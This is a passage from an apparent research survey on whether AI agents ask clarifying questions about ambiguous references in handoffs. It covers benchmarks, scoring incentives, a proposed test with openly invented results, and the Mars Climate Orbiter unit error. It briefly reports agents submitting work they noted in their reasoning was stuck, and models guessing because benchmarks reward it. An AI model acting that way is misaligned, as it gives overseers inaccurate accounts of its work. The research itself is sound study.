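A person might not have asked either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) tests this with records of people playing a building game in Minecraft, in which an architect who can see the target structure gives instructions to a builder who places the blocks. The paper combines two earlier sets of annotations for 100 of these dialogues, one marking ambiguous references and the other marking questions.

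The players asked for clarification in 77% of the dialogues, but mostly about missing details, such as the color or orientation of blocks. Of the 40 references annotated as having two or more possible referents, only one came close to being the subject of a later clarification question. Sixteen of the 40 concerned objects in the game, such as "the red end" of a row, and the builders asked about none of them at the time.

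Among language models given the same dialogues, Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of the 16 references, and DeepSeek-R1 8B asked about three. The comparison is uneven because the prompt required the models to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear. Llama 2 13B asked about none of the references at first and about three after the researchers added a worked example of step-by-step reasoning. In that example, the builder asks which of three blue blocks the architect means, so the model may have copied the kind of question it was shown.

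The human players in this game therefore didn't usually ask about ambiguous references, and they had good reasons not to. Many of the ambiguous words were harmless, such as "that" in "that's perfect". Builders also tended to act first and then ask "like that?", which gave the architect a chance to correct them. When one builder misread "the previous one", the architect replied "not the one you just placed", and the builder fixed the mistake. Mistakes were visible and easy to undo, so in the cost model *d* was high and *u* was low. When a subagent emails an outside company, its mistakes are neither visible nor easy to undo.

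People rarely ask for clarification in other settings either, though they ask more often than older models did. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compared human replies with GPT-3.5's replies at the same points in a conversation. Clarifications made up 3.1% of the human replies in emotional support chats and 3.8% in language lessons, compared with 0% and 0.6% of the model's replies.

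### Scoring that gives a question no credit

Models may answer despite noticing an ambiguity because their developers judge them by tests that reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If there are ten people named Alex and no clue which one is meant, a guess still earns 0.1 points on average.

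If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of earning one point earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average, which is above zero only when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). A test designer who wants models to answer only when their confidence is above a threshold *t* can therefore set the penalty *k* to *t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

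This matches the earlier cost model, in which asking is better than guessing when *p* is less than 1 − *c*/*L*. A benchmark that scores both a question and a wrong answer as zero in effect sets *c* equal to *L*, so the threshold is zero and asking is never better than guessing.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of them was SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), notes that such scoring also gives no credit for asking for clarification. This is true if the grader reads only the first reply. The argument is weaker for tests with a simulated user, such as tau-bench, where an agent can ask a question and still earn full marks.

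The argument also assumes that benchmark scores shape how developers build and choose models. An experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows how this could happen. Four leading models answered 4,326 factual questions twice, and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but also accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at that number would reject the check. With a one-point penalty for errors, GPT-5's average score would have risen from 0.05 to 0.28.

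Other experiments varied what the prompt said about scoring. Given the same questions with no mention of scoring, GPT-5-mini left 63.2% unanswered and got 20.8% wrong. When the prompt said that only correct answers earned credit and told it to guess, it left 1.5% unanswered and got 76.7% wrong, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. The four leading models abstained more as the stated reward for abstaining grew. But under scoring equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

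These results show that models adjust how much they guess when told the stakes, but not that zero-credit scoring made them guess in the first place. Showing that would take a training experiment. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) comes closer. It trained models on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an unjustified refusal, then compared how often they refused unanswerable problems before and after training. Its title calls the effect a tax, though an unsolvable maths problem is quite different from a name that fits two people.

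Some evaluations now penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, scores a wrong answer below an abstention, and Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 that deducts a point for each error.

### Preference training on single replies

Developers also have people or other models compare candidate replies, then train the model to produce more replies like the preferred ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages questions because raters judge each reply without seeing what would follow it. An answer that assumes one meaning looks complete to them, but they can't see whether a question would lead to a better answer. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) adds that raters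 may find even an incorrect answer more helpful than a question.

The data partly support this. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* found questions of any kind in 13.8% of preferred replies and 18.4% of rejected ones in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of machine-generated preferences.

To test the effect of training, the same researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in two stages. Training on example conversations had no measurable effect on whether the model used clarifications, follow-up questions and acknowledgements where people did. Training on UltraFeedback's preferences then steadily reduced the model's agreement with people. For clarifications, the correlation between the amount of training and agreement was −0.78.

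That result is about when the model asked, not how often. The model's clarification rate was 0.5% before preference training and 0.9% after, a difference within the margin of error. In a separate group of models trained on human preferences, the three kinds of reply together became 7% to 12% less frequent. So the evidence that preference training makes models ask at the wrong times is stronger than the evidence that it makes them ask rarely.

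Zhang and colleagues changed the preferences used in training instead. They simulated users' answers to each clarifying question and preferred whichever reply led to the right final answer, favouring a direct answer in a tie. Before this training, three models that could either ask or answer asked in 12%, 40% and 43% of cases; afterwards, they asked in 56% to 61%. Ratings that take the next turn into account can therefore produce more questions. The experiment had no matching group trained on single-reply ratings, so it doesn't show how many questions those ratings remove.

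### Instructions to keep working

A developer may also tell an agent to finish a job without interrupting anyone. This would plausibly make it guess more often, but none of these experiments tested the effect of such an instruction.

Several studies have varied instructions that encourage caution. The line that Zhao and colleagues added to their prompts, telling agents not to choose for the user, also made many agents hesitate when there was only one record. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* reports a similar side effect from telling GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions when necessary and to use follow-up questions. Follow-ups rose from 11% to 42% of its replies, well above the 28% for people, and its added clarifying questions did not come where people had asked them. It seems easier to instruct a model to ask more questions than to ask them at the right time.

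Part of the gap that Su and Cardie found may also come from the prompt in their first evaluation, which asked for an answer. But a further test suggests that letting the model refuse would not have closed the gap. With a setting named "refuse if ambiguous", GPT-4.1 still answered 52% of the ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 53% originally. If it had refused every question that it called ambiguous in the judging task, it could not have scored above about 25%.

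### What "prefers guessing" can still mean

Some models clearly have no general preference for guessing. GPT-5-mini left most factual questions unanswered until prompted to guess. The newest Claude and GPT models that Zhao and colleagues tested always stopped when they saw a count of two, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the 36 earlier agents, almost always did. All of these models are newer than any in Su and Cardie's main comparison.

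"Prefers guessing" can still describe what a model does by default. When asked for an answer, GPT-4.1 almost always picked one meaning, even for questions it would call ambiguous if asked whether they were. The phrase can also mean that a model's threshold for answering is too low, as it was for the four leading models that lost points under a stated penalty. It poorly describes an agent whose search doesn't show it the second record.

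No experiment in this group involved one agent briefing another, so any conclusion about handoffs is an inference. But a brief resembles the conditions in which models asked for clarification least often, because it is phrased as a command, the receiver usually has files to work from, and the sender expects a finished result.

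## Benchmarks and tests of whether agents ask in time

Each question in Su and Cardie's test ended with a single reply. An agent on a longer job has many chances to ask, and it may discover only halfway through that it needs to. Several groups have built benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) to measure whether agents ask and how much the answers help. In nearly all of them, the agent gets its instructions from a simulated person, not another agent.

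### How researchers build a clarification benchmark

The usual method starts with a task that agents can already solve. Researchers remove part of the instructions or make it vague, then give the agent a tool for asking questions. A language model that has the original instructions usually answers them. The researchers score whether the agent noticed the gap, whether its questions were about the gap, and whether it finished the task correctly. Since agents can do the complete version, a lower score on the altered version probably reflects the missing information rather than a lack of skill.

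*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) automated much of this work. A language model splits the instructions into pieces and rates each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether the task would fail without it) and guessability (whether an agent could infer it). The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability), so a piece rated 1 for criticality and 0.5 for guessability scores 0.5.

Pu and colleagues then test whether the gap matters by running agents on each variant several times. They call the gap outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed and others end differently, and benign if every run succeeds, because agents can work out what is missing. The final set has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

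They discard variants that have become a different but complete task. Without the age range, for example, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a clear request for all users, and the agent has no reason to ask.

### Precision, recall and over-asking

Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were about a gap. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks eight questions. Four of the questions are each about a different gap, and the other four are about things the agent could have looked up. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/8, or 50%.

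The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 62% here. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) uses this score because it penalises an agent for asking too much as well as too little. In the paper's example, an agent that needs 50 questions to reach the same 80% recall has a precision of 8% and an F1 score of 14.5%.

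Researchers also need complete tasks to measure how often an agent asks for clarification when nothing is missing, because precision and recall don't capture this. An agent that asks on 3 of 20 complete tasks has an over-asking rate of 15%. If a benchmark contained only blurred tasks, an agent that began every job with the same sensible question could seem to have good judgment about when to ask.

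Accuracy alone can also mislead. If half the tasks are fully specified and half are vague, an agent that never asks is right half the time. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found this with Qwen 3 Coder, which scored 50% because it never asked.

### Five benchmarks compared

Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 500 real software issues, keeping the technical terms but removing much of the detail. Their benchmark, Ambig-SWE, compares agents given the full issue, the shortened issue alone, or the shortened issue and a simulated user.

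Elfeki and colleagues put three to five gaps in each of 300 coding and database tasks. An agent must resolve every gap to pass a task, and it discovers many of them only while working. In the database tasks, the share of gaps that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about was 11% when it had the task description but no tools for inspecting the database, and 63% when it had the tools. A round of questions before work starts would therefore miss most of the gaps.

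*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of 211 multi-step search questions, mostly in Chinese, that contain 463 ambiguities in total. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), the newest of the five benchmarks, tests five models in each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools. Each of its 48 tasks has a complete version and six variants in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. With three runs of each version for every pairing of model and harness, the total was 20,160 runs.

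| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Who answers | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambig-SWE | 500 coding issues | 6 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4, when made to ask, reached 89% of its full-information score |
| LHAW | 285 variants of tool, office and coding tasks | 5 | A language model | Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of complete tool tasks, 47% of the variants, and 78% of the variants when it could ask |
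| HiL-Bench | 300 coding and database tasks, 1,131 gaps | 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of complete database tasks and 38% when it had to ask |
| DiscoBench | 211 search questions, 463 ambiguities | 11 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 81% of clear questions and 41% of ambiguous ones |
| AM-Bench | 48 tasks, six variants of each | 5, in 4 harnesses | Nobody | Average success was 77% on complete tasks and between 0% and 34% on the variants |

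The percentages come from different tasks and rules, so comparing them doesn't show which benchmark is harder. For example, LHAW and HiL-Bench count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

### Why a chance to ask recovers only part of the loss

Agents often ask about some gaps and miss others, and finding most of the gaps isn't enough. In the database tasks of HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 62% of the gaps. At that rate, if the gaps were independent, an agent would close all the gaps in a four-gap task in only 15% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 38% of the time. Opus solved 38% of the tasks, but the exact match is a coincidence, since the gaps are not fully independent and Opus also failed for other reasons.

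On the coding tasks, no model asked about more than 39% of the gaps. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models know so much about common programming practice that they fill gaps with typical solutions, even when these are wrong for the task. In 45% of the failures they classed as alignment failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Earlier experiments with simple questions also found that models can notice a problem without asking about it.

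More questions don't guarantee more progress. In the tool tasks of LHAW, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, yet the share of variants solved rose by the same 32 percentage points for both when they could ask. Agents asked less when the user was described as busy. Sonnet asked 266 questions in 300 runs when its prompt described a supervisor waiting to help, but 124 when it described a busy executive, and it made less progress on the tasks with the executive.

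Some of the loss comes from models making imperfect use of the answers they get, rather than from failing to ask. In one condition of *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), the model received the right clarification without having to request it, and its code was still slightly worse than code written from complete requirements.

Asking for clarification can also do harm. *Drift-Bench* (2026) tests agents with several types of simulated user in two kinds of environment. Clarification helped when agents could inspect the state of the system they were changing, but made results worse when they could see only tool responses, apparently because the longer conversation overloaded their context. A subagent that works through a few narrow tools may have the same problem.

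### Prompts that encourage questions

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested three prompts. The most neutral said that the agent could ask questions, and the strongest warned that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often three models asked within their first three turns.

| Model | Neutral: shortened issues | Neutral: full issues | Strong: shortened issues | Strong: full issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
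| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Encouragement to ask made Sonnet 4 more selective, whereas Llama asked about nearly everything. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and shortened issues are easy to recognise because they look very different from full ones. The results are therefore more useful as evidence that a prompt can have opposite effects on different models.

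Tao and colleagues found a similar limit with newer models. Across ten models, a reminder to watch for ambiguity raised the average F1 score for detecting it from 45% to 65%, but raised the share of correct final answers only from 29% to 34%. Models that asked the right questions also did not necessarily ask often. Qwen3.6-Max asked a question in only about one task in 14, but 95% of its questions were the right ones.

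The harness can affect how often an agent asks for clarification as much as the model does. Huang and colleagues found that agents in one harness, NullClaw, asked in 27% of underspecified runs on average, while the same models in the other three harnesses asked in 9% to 11%. A model's asking rate in one product may therefore not hold in another.

### Searching instead of asking

One DiscoBench question begins with a game by Pathea Games that "won an award". Two games fit, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*, and the user means *Sandrock*. The next steps concern the publisher of an earlier game in the series and another title from that publisher. An agent that chooses *Portia* can still find a publisher and carry on. Tao and colleagues call this silent cascading, because nothing in the later steps shows that the agent chose the wrong game.

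A comparison of nine models covered the 146 ambiguous points that all nine had reached. When agents searched and then asked the user, they got past the point correctly 93% of the time. When they guessed after three or fewer searches, they were right 57% of the time, and when they searched more than three times without asking, they were right 52% of the time.

More searching led to worse results. An agent can learn from the web that two games won awards, but not which one the user has in mind, so further searches add candidates and details without settling the choice. Tao and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps searching has often noticed the competing candidates, and that its mistake is failing to ask about them.

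The agents chose how much to search and probably searched more at the harder points, so the comparison doesn't show that searching itself makes guesses worse. The difference is also small, and MiniMax-M2.7 did slightly better after more searches. The stronger finding is the gap of about 40 points between asking and either kind of guessing, although the simulated user always has the right clue, which makes asking look as good as it can.

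The advice to look something up before asking is less useful when the answer exists only in the sender's history. In that case, a second or third search mostly delays the same guess.

### Vague words and missing words

A handoff is more likely to contain a vague phrase such as "the file" than an obvious blank. Pu and colleagues compared the two by deleting a detail in some variants and replacing it with vague wording in others. They report that phrases like "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions and suggest that a deletion is easier to notice. However, all 285 variants in the final benchmark use deletion, so its main results don't cover vague phrases like "the launch document".

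AM-Bench tests both ambiguous and missing goals. Agents succeeded in 25% of runs with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing one, but nobody answered their questions in these tests. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task. This raised the estimated success rates to 32% with an ambiguous goal and 37% with a missing one. The larger gain for missing goals fits Pu and colleagues' suggestion that agents are more likely to ask when information is plainly absent.

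The order did not reverse for context (the people, files and data sources that a task refers to). The estimated success rates were 34% with ambiguous context and 29% with missing context. The estimates are also generous, since they are based on the assumption that every question produced complete information.

Missing constraints were the hardest to notice. When the instructions left out a rule about which data or actions were off limits, agents finished the work in 78% of runs but broke the rule so often that no run counted as a success. Blaming an agent for breaking a rule it never received is harsh, but the result is a good reason for senders to put restrictions in the brief. A receiver that finishes the job without difficulty has little reason to ask about them.

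### Early failure and the timing of answers

An agent fails early if it stops or asks before the first action that depends on the unsettled term. "Failure" here means only that the agent hasn't completed the job without help. Early failure is often the best available result, because nobody has to undo anything. For example, a subagent that doesn't know which Alex to write to fails early if it asks before sharing the file or sending an email.

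*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how the value of an answer depends on when it arrives. The researchers took 84 variants from LHAW and removed the agents' tool for asking questions. Instead, they inserted the missing information as a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the complete task normally took. In other runs, the agents had the information from the start or never received it.

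The paper explains the expected decline with a bound. Let *V*(*t*) be the value of an answer at time *t*, and let *C*(*t*) be the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing detail. Then *V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0)(1 − *C*(*t*)). If three of the first four actions depended on the detail, an answer after the fourth is worth at most a quarter as much as one at the start.

The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts. A task with a missing goal doesn't specify what to produce, and a task with a missing input doesn't specify which data source or file to use.

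| Tasks and missing detail | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool tasks, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Short tool tasks, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Coding tasks, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Coding tasks, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

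In the short tool tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions, an answer about the goal helped almost as much after 10% of the run as at the start, but by 70% it did not help at all. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. The coding results contradict this, since agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through solved 71% of tasks, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. A likely reason is that an agent can rewrite code, whereas the bound assumes that earlier actions can't be undone, which is much closer to true of an email sent to the wrong person.

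Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. In the coding tasks with a missing input, agents that got the information at 10% did better than agents that had it from the start, which must be partly chance.

The researchers also gave three models the tool for asking and watched 100 sessions of each on office tasks that were all missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Because every task was missing something, a high asking rate is not in itself over-asking, though the paper calls GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier.

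The percentage of the run completed when an agent asks a question is only a rough guide to whether it asked in time. If emailing Alex is the last of ten steps, a question after the ninth is still in time, but if sharing the file is the second step, a question after the third is too late. A better measure counts steps from the first action that depends on the unsettled term.

### Two models describing the same shapes

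*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, November 2026) comes closest to testing reference between agents. It has pairs of GPT-4o agents solve four kinds of puzzle by talking. In one, the first agent sees a sequence of four abstract shapes but can't move anything. The second has eight shapes to choose from and must reproduce the sequence from the first agent's descriptions. If the first agent says "the one that looks like a kneeling person" and the second picks a different shape from the one the first meant, the two have attached different referents to the same phrase.

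The pairs completed 34 of 100 such puzzles within 30 turns. People succeed in 78% to 96% of similar tasks, but the comparison is rough because the tasks and participants differed. On the other three puzzles, which relied less on describing unfamiliar shapes, the pairs succeeded 55% to 80% of the time.

Hernandez and Wilson used GPT-4o to find the problems in all 400 conversations, then grouped similar problems with a clustering algorithm. Poor grounding, such as vague descriptions that never led to a shared understanding, occurred in 63% of failed conversations and 42% of successful ones. The gap was larger for failure to use feedback, which occurred in 79% of failed conversations and 22% of successful ones. For example, one agent learned that two of its four shapes were wrong, tried another sequence, and then submitted the rejected one again.

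The researchers then added instructions to describe things precisely, confirm a shared understanding, treat first interpretations as hypotheses, and change strategy after two failures. Success on the shape puzzle rose to 46% in 50 conversations. That increase could be due to chance, but the increase across all four puzzles, from 60.5% to 70.5%, was statistically significant.

These results come from a single model first released in 2024, and some failures may reflect trouble seeing the images more than trouble communicating. Other evidence is mixed. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested human, AI and mixed pairs on matching pictures of objects with no obvious names, and concluded that the models could not produce and interpret descriptions smoothly over several turns. By contrast, *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026)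 states in its title that agents succeed in such games without forming "conceptual pacts", names that two partners settle on together.

PARLEY also differs from a normal handoff because its mismatches aren't silent. Both agents know that the descriptions are the hard part, can talk for many turns, and learn after each attempt how many shapes are wrong. A subagent with a brief has none of these advantages. But "the launch document" is much easier to describe than an abstract shape, so the 34% is a poor guide to how often briefs go wrong.

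### What these tests leave out for handoffs

In four of the five benchmarks, the person with the answer is always available and well informed, while in AM-Bench that person never answers. In a handoff between agents, the sending agent may have finished its run, lost the relevant part of its history, or misunderstood the task. Ambig-SWE, LHAW and HiL-Bench compare agents that can ask with agents that can't, but none of the five benchmarks lets the agent ask in every run while varying whether anyone replies.

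Most of the gaps are also missing details, but a referential mismatch requires a term that each agent can interpret consistently in its own context. LHAW's filter removes some of the most silent cases, such as a brief for "all users" that looks like a complete task even though the sender's whole conversation was about users aged 18 to 34.

Scoring by the final result gives credit for lucky guesses. HiL-Bench largely avoids this by using gaps that agents can hardly ever guess, but when two people share a name, an agent that guesses has a 50% chance of picking the right one. DiscoBench's pass rate counts lucky guesses as correct. None of the five benchmarks varies whether a second candidate appears in the search results. The retail test with two customers of the same name did vary this, but the sender was a simulated customer.

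Agents' messages are also an unreliable guide to whether they agree. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes negotiations in which agents divided a shared supply. In 15.7% of rounds they claimed more than there was, often after apparently agreeing on a split. Sometimes the agent that had proposed the split worked out a new one from scratch. Checking only the messages would have missed the problem, although an agent contradicting its own proposal isn't referential mismatch.

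### A paired test for handoffs

A test designed for handoffs could use the same brief in different circumstances. Suppose an orchestrator has agreed with the manager which Alex must approve the announcement. Its subagent receives the brief "Give Alex access to the customer announcement and email Alex for approval." The announcement is easy to find, so "Alex" is the only term in doubt, and giving access is the first action that depends on which Alex is meant.

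The test varies three things, which gives eight conditions:

- The address book contains one Alex or two.
- A search for "Alex" either returns every match and states that the list is complete, or returns only the first match with no sign of others.
- The orchestrator can answer questions, or it has finished and messages to it get no reply.

When there are two people, the orchestrator means each of them in half of the runs, so a guess is right half the time. Searching for a full name always finds the right person, so a subagent that gets an answer can finish the job.

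The proposed test would record which address book entry the orchestrator means and which one the subagent uses. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a precedent in which a language model labelled the intended and interpreted referents separately for about 13,000 expressions in recorded conversations about maps. People sometimes appeared to agree while referring to different things, particularly when their maps showed different numbers of the same landmark. The paper treats this finding as suggestive because a language model did the labelling. In the proposed test, the tool calls would show directly which entry the subagent used.

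This test needs four scores. The first counts wrong actions, in which the subagent emails or gives access to anyone other than the intended Alex. The second is completion, which means that the subagent does both for the right Alex and for nobody else. The third is over-asking, the share of runs in which the subagent asks a question when a complete search shows only one Alex. The fourth records the step at which the subagent first stopped to ask or refuse, and whether it had already given anyone access. The table shows invented results for one subagent, with 100 runs in each condition.

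| Search | People named Alex | Sender | Asked | Asked before giving access | Wrong action | Completed | Handed back, no wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | Can answer | 6 | 6 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Complete | 2 | Can answer | 80 | 72 | 14 | 86 | 0 |
| First match only | 1 | Can answer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| First match only | 2 | Can answer | 10 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| Complete | 1 | Cannot | 6 | 6 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
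| Complete | 2 | Cannot | 80 | 72 | 29 | 25 | 46 |
| First match only | 1 | Cannot | 10 | 10 | 0 | 96 | 4 |
| First match only | 2 | Cannot | 10 | 10 | 48 | 48 | 4 |

In 100 runs with two visible candidates and a sender who could answer, the subagent asked in time and succeeded in 72. It never asked in 20 runs and guessed right in 10 of them. In the other eight, it asked only after giving someone access, and in four of those it had happened to pick the right person. An ordinary benchmark would report 86% completion because it would also count the 14 runs in which the subagent picked the right person without asking in time. The subagent's over-asking rate was 6%, so it did not get the 72 successes by asking about everything.

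When the search returned only the first match, the subagent asked in 10% of runs, both when there was one Alex and when there were two, in line with the limit Zhao and colleagues proved. The 45 wrong actions are therefore a reason to fix the address book so that a search returns every match, which reduces them to 14 in this example.

With two visible candidates, wrong actions rise from 14 to 29 when the sender is absent. In 72 runs the subagent asked in time but got no reply. In 30 of these it guessed when it should have handed the task back, and it chose the wrong person 15 times. A benchmark in which the user always replies would not have revealed this weakness.

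Two simple strategies serve as reference points for the scores. A subagent that never asks has an over-asking rate of 0%, but it picks the wrong person in half of the runs with two candidates. One that always asks first makes no mistakes as long as the sender can answer, but its over-asking rate is 100%. A single combined score would not show which of these strategies an agent resembles.

The test needs one more control, in which the search lists both people but the subagent's instructions state that Alex Moreno in legal approves all announcements. Without it, a subagent could score perfectly by asking whenever it sees two names. Researchers would also need many versions with different names, files and categories. With 100 independent runs, a wrong-action rate of 14% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and repeated runs of one scenario provide less information than independent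 runs.

A fixed brief tests only the receiver. A second version would also test the orchestrator by having it write the brief from the full conversation history. Some briefs would identify Alex Moreno unambiguously, while others would just say "Alex". Since the test records both agents' referents, the share of all handoffs in which the receiver takes a wrong action without asking a question would directly measure how often silent referential mismatches occur in that system.

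## What typed messages and schemas catch and what they miss

An orchestrator that writes its brief in ordinary language can refer to someone as "Alex" without specifying which Alex. If it has to fill in a form that requires the recipient's number in the address book, it must first work out which Alex it means. Typed messages are appealing for this reason. They follow a schema, a machine-checkable description of the fields a message must contain and the kind of value each may hold. A program called a validator rejects any message that doesn't fit the schema.

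### The same brief as a form

The invented brief was "Update the launch document and send it to Alex." A developer who expects many handoffs like this could replace the sentence with five required fields.

| Field | What the schema allows | Value in this handoff |
|---|---|---|
| document_id | "doc_" and a number | doc_318 |
| new_launch_date | A calendar date | 2027-03-10 |
| recipient_id | "person_" and a number | person_27 |
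| channel | "email" or "chat" | email |
| purpose | "approval" or "information" | approval |

The form deals well with underspecification, because the orchestrator can't send it without the launch date that "update" left out.

It also makes the sender, rather than the receiver, choose which Alex is meant. The orchestrator has to look Alex up to fill in the number, and may find two entries. It can choose Alex Moreno because it has the manager's conversation in its context window, whereas the subagent could only have asked or guessed.

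### What passes validation

Suppose doc_319 is the internal launch plan and person_31 is Alex Chen at the partner company. The table shows what the validator does with six faulty versions of the form.

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| No launch date | Rejected, because a required field is missing |
| "Next Wednesday" as the launch date | Rejected, because the value is not a calendar date |
| "Fax" as the channel | Rejected, because the value is not on the list |
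| person_31 as the recipient | Passes |
| doc_319 as the document | Passes |
| 2027-03-03, the old launch date | Passes |

Units and time zones cause the same problem. If the form had a field for the advertising budget, it would accept "50" whether the sender meant dollars or thousands of dollars. A field for when to send the email would accept "09:00" with no time zone, but 9 a.m. in New York that day is five hours later than 9 a.m. in London.

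The validator sees only the message and the schema, and neither contains the manager's conversation. It therefore treats person_31 the same way whether the orchestrator meant Chen or meant Moreno and used Chen's number by mistake. A developer could add a check that the number exists in the address book, which would catch an invented person_99 but not this mistake, because both Alexes are in the address book.

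A wrong identifier can be harder for the receiver to notice than a vague name. A subagent that gets "Alex" may search the address book and find two people, but a subagent that gets person_31 retrieves a single record and has no reason to look further. GPT-5's brief about the Lord Huron song had the same problem because it described the wrong thing precisely.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

In September 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite meant to orbit Mars, because one program passed numbers to another in the wrong unit. Lockheed Martin Astronautics operated the spacecraft, and a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory navigated it. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a file passed between them.

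The spacecraft controlled its orientation with flywheels and regularly fired small thrusters to stop them from building up too much momentum. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft slightly off course. Ground software calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to the file. The navigation software used these values to estimate the trajectory.

A written interface specification defined the file's format and its units, which were newton-seconds, but the ground software wrote pound-force seconds. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so an impulse of 10 pound-force seconds is about 44.5 newton-seconds. The file would contain the number 10, and the navigation software would read it as 10 newton-seconds, underestimating the impulse by a factor of about 4.45.

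Each error was small, but the errors added up because the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected during the nine-month journey. The navigators aimed for a closest approach of 226 km. Later calculations put the actual distance at 57 km, below the 80 km minimum that the spacecraft could survive.

Engineers had to fix the file's format errors during the flight, but nobody identified its unit error until six days after the loss. The format errors, along with incorrectly specified data about the spacecraft's orientation, kept the navigators from using the file at all for the first four months. Within about a week of being able to read it, the navigators noticed that the file seemed to understate the effect of the firings. However, they could measure only the part of each push along the line between Earth and the spacecraft, and most of the push was at right angles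 to that line.

This closely fits the definition of silent referential mismatch, although people and conventional software made the mistake, not AI agents. Each program was internally consistent, but the same number stood for one quantity in the sending program and another in the receiving program. The file gave no unit, so the warning signs came from comparing it with tracking data.

A type that included the unit would have exposed the mismatch. If the file had contained "10 lbf·s" and the navigation software had required newton-seconds, the software would have rejected the value or converted it to 44.5 N·s. But the thruster data entered the ground software in English units, and if a programmer had then labelled the output "N·s" because the specification required it, the file would have passed with a false label. It is safer to attach the unit to the manufacturer's figures and carry it through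 every calculation, so that nobody has to add a label at the end.

The specification didn't prevent the loss because nobody enforced it. NASA (2009) wrote in a safety message that neither the programmers nor the testers had used it properly, and that investigators found no evidence of complete end-to-end testing. The spacecraft also calculated the same information in the correct units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators learned of this only long after launch. According to the investigation board, an early comparison with the tracking data might have revealed the problem.

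### Building a stronger contract

Developers can change a schema in several ways to make a wrong referent easier to catch. The first is to replace names with stable identifiers. The identifier person_27 still refers to the same person if another Alex joins the company. A file path is less reliable because someone can move the file or save a different one in its place.

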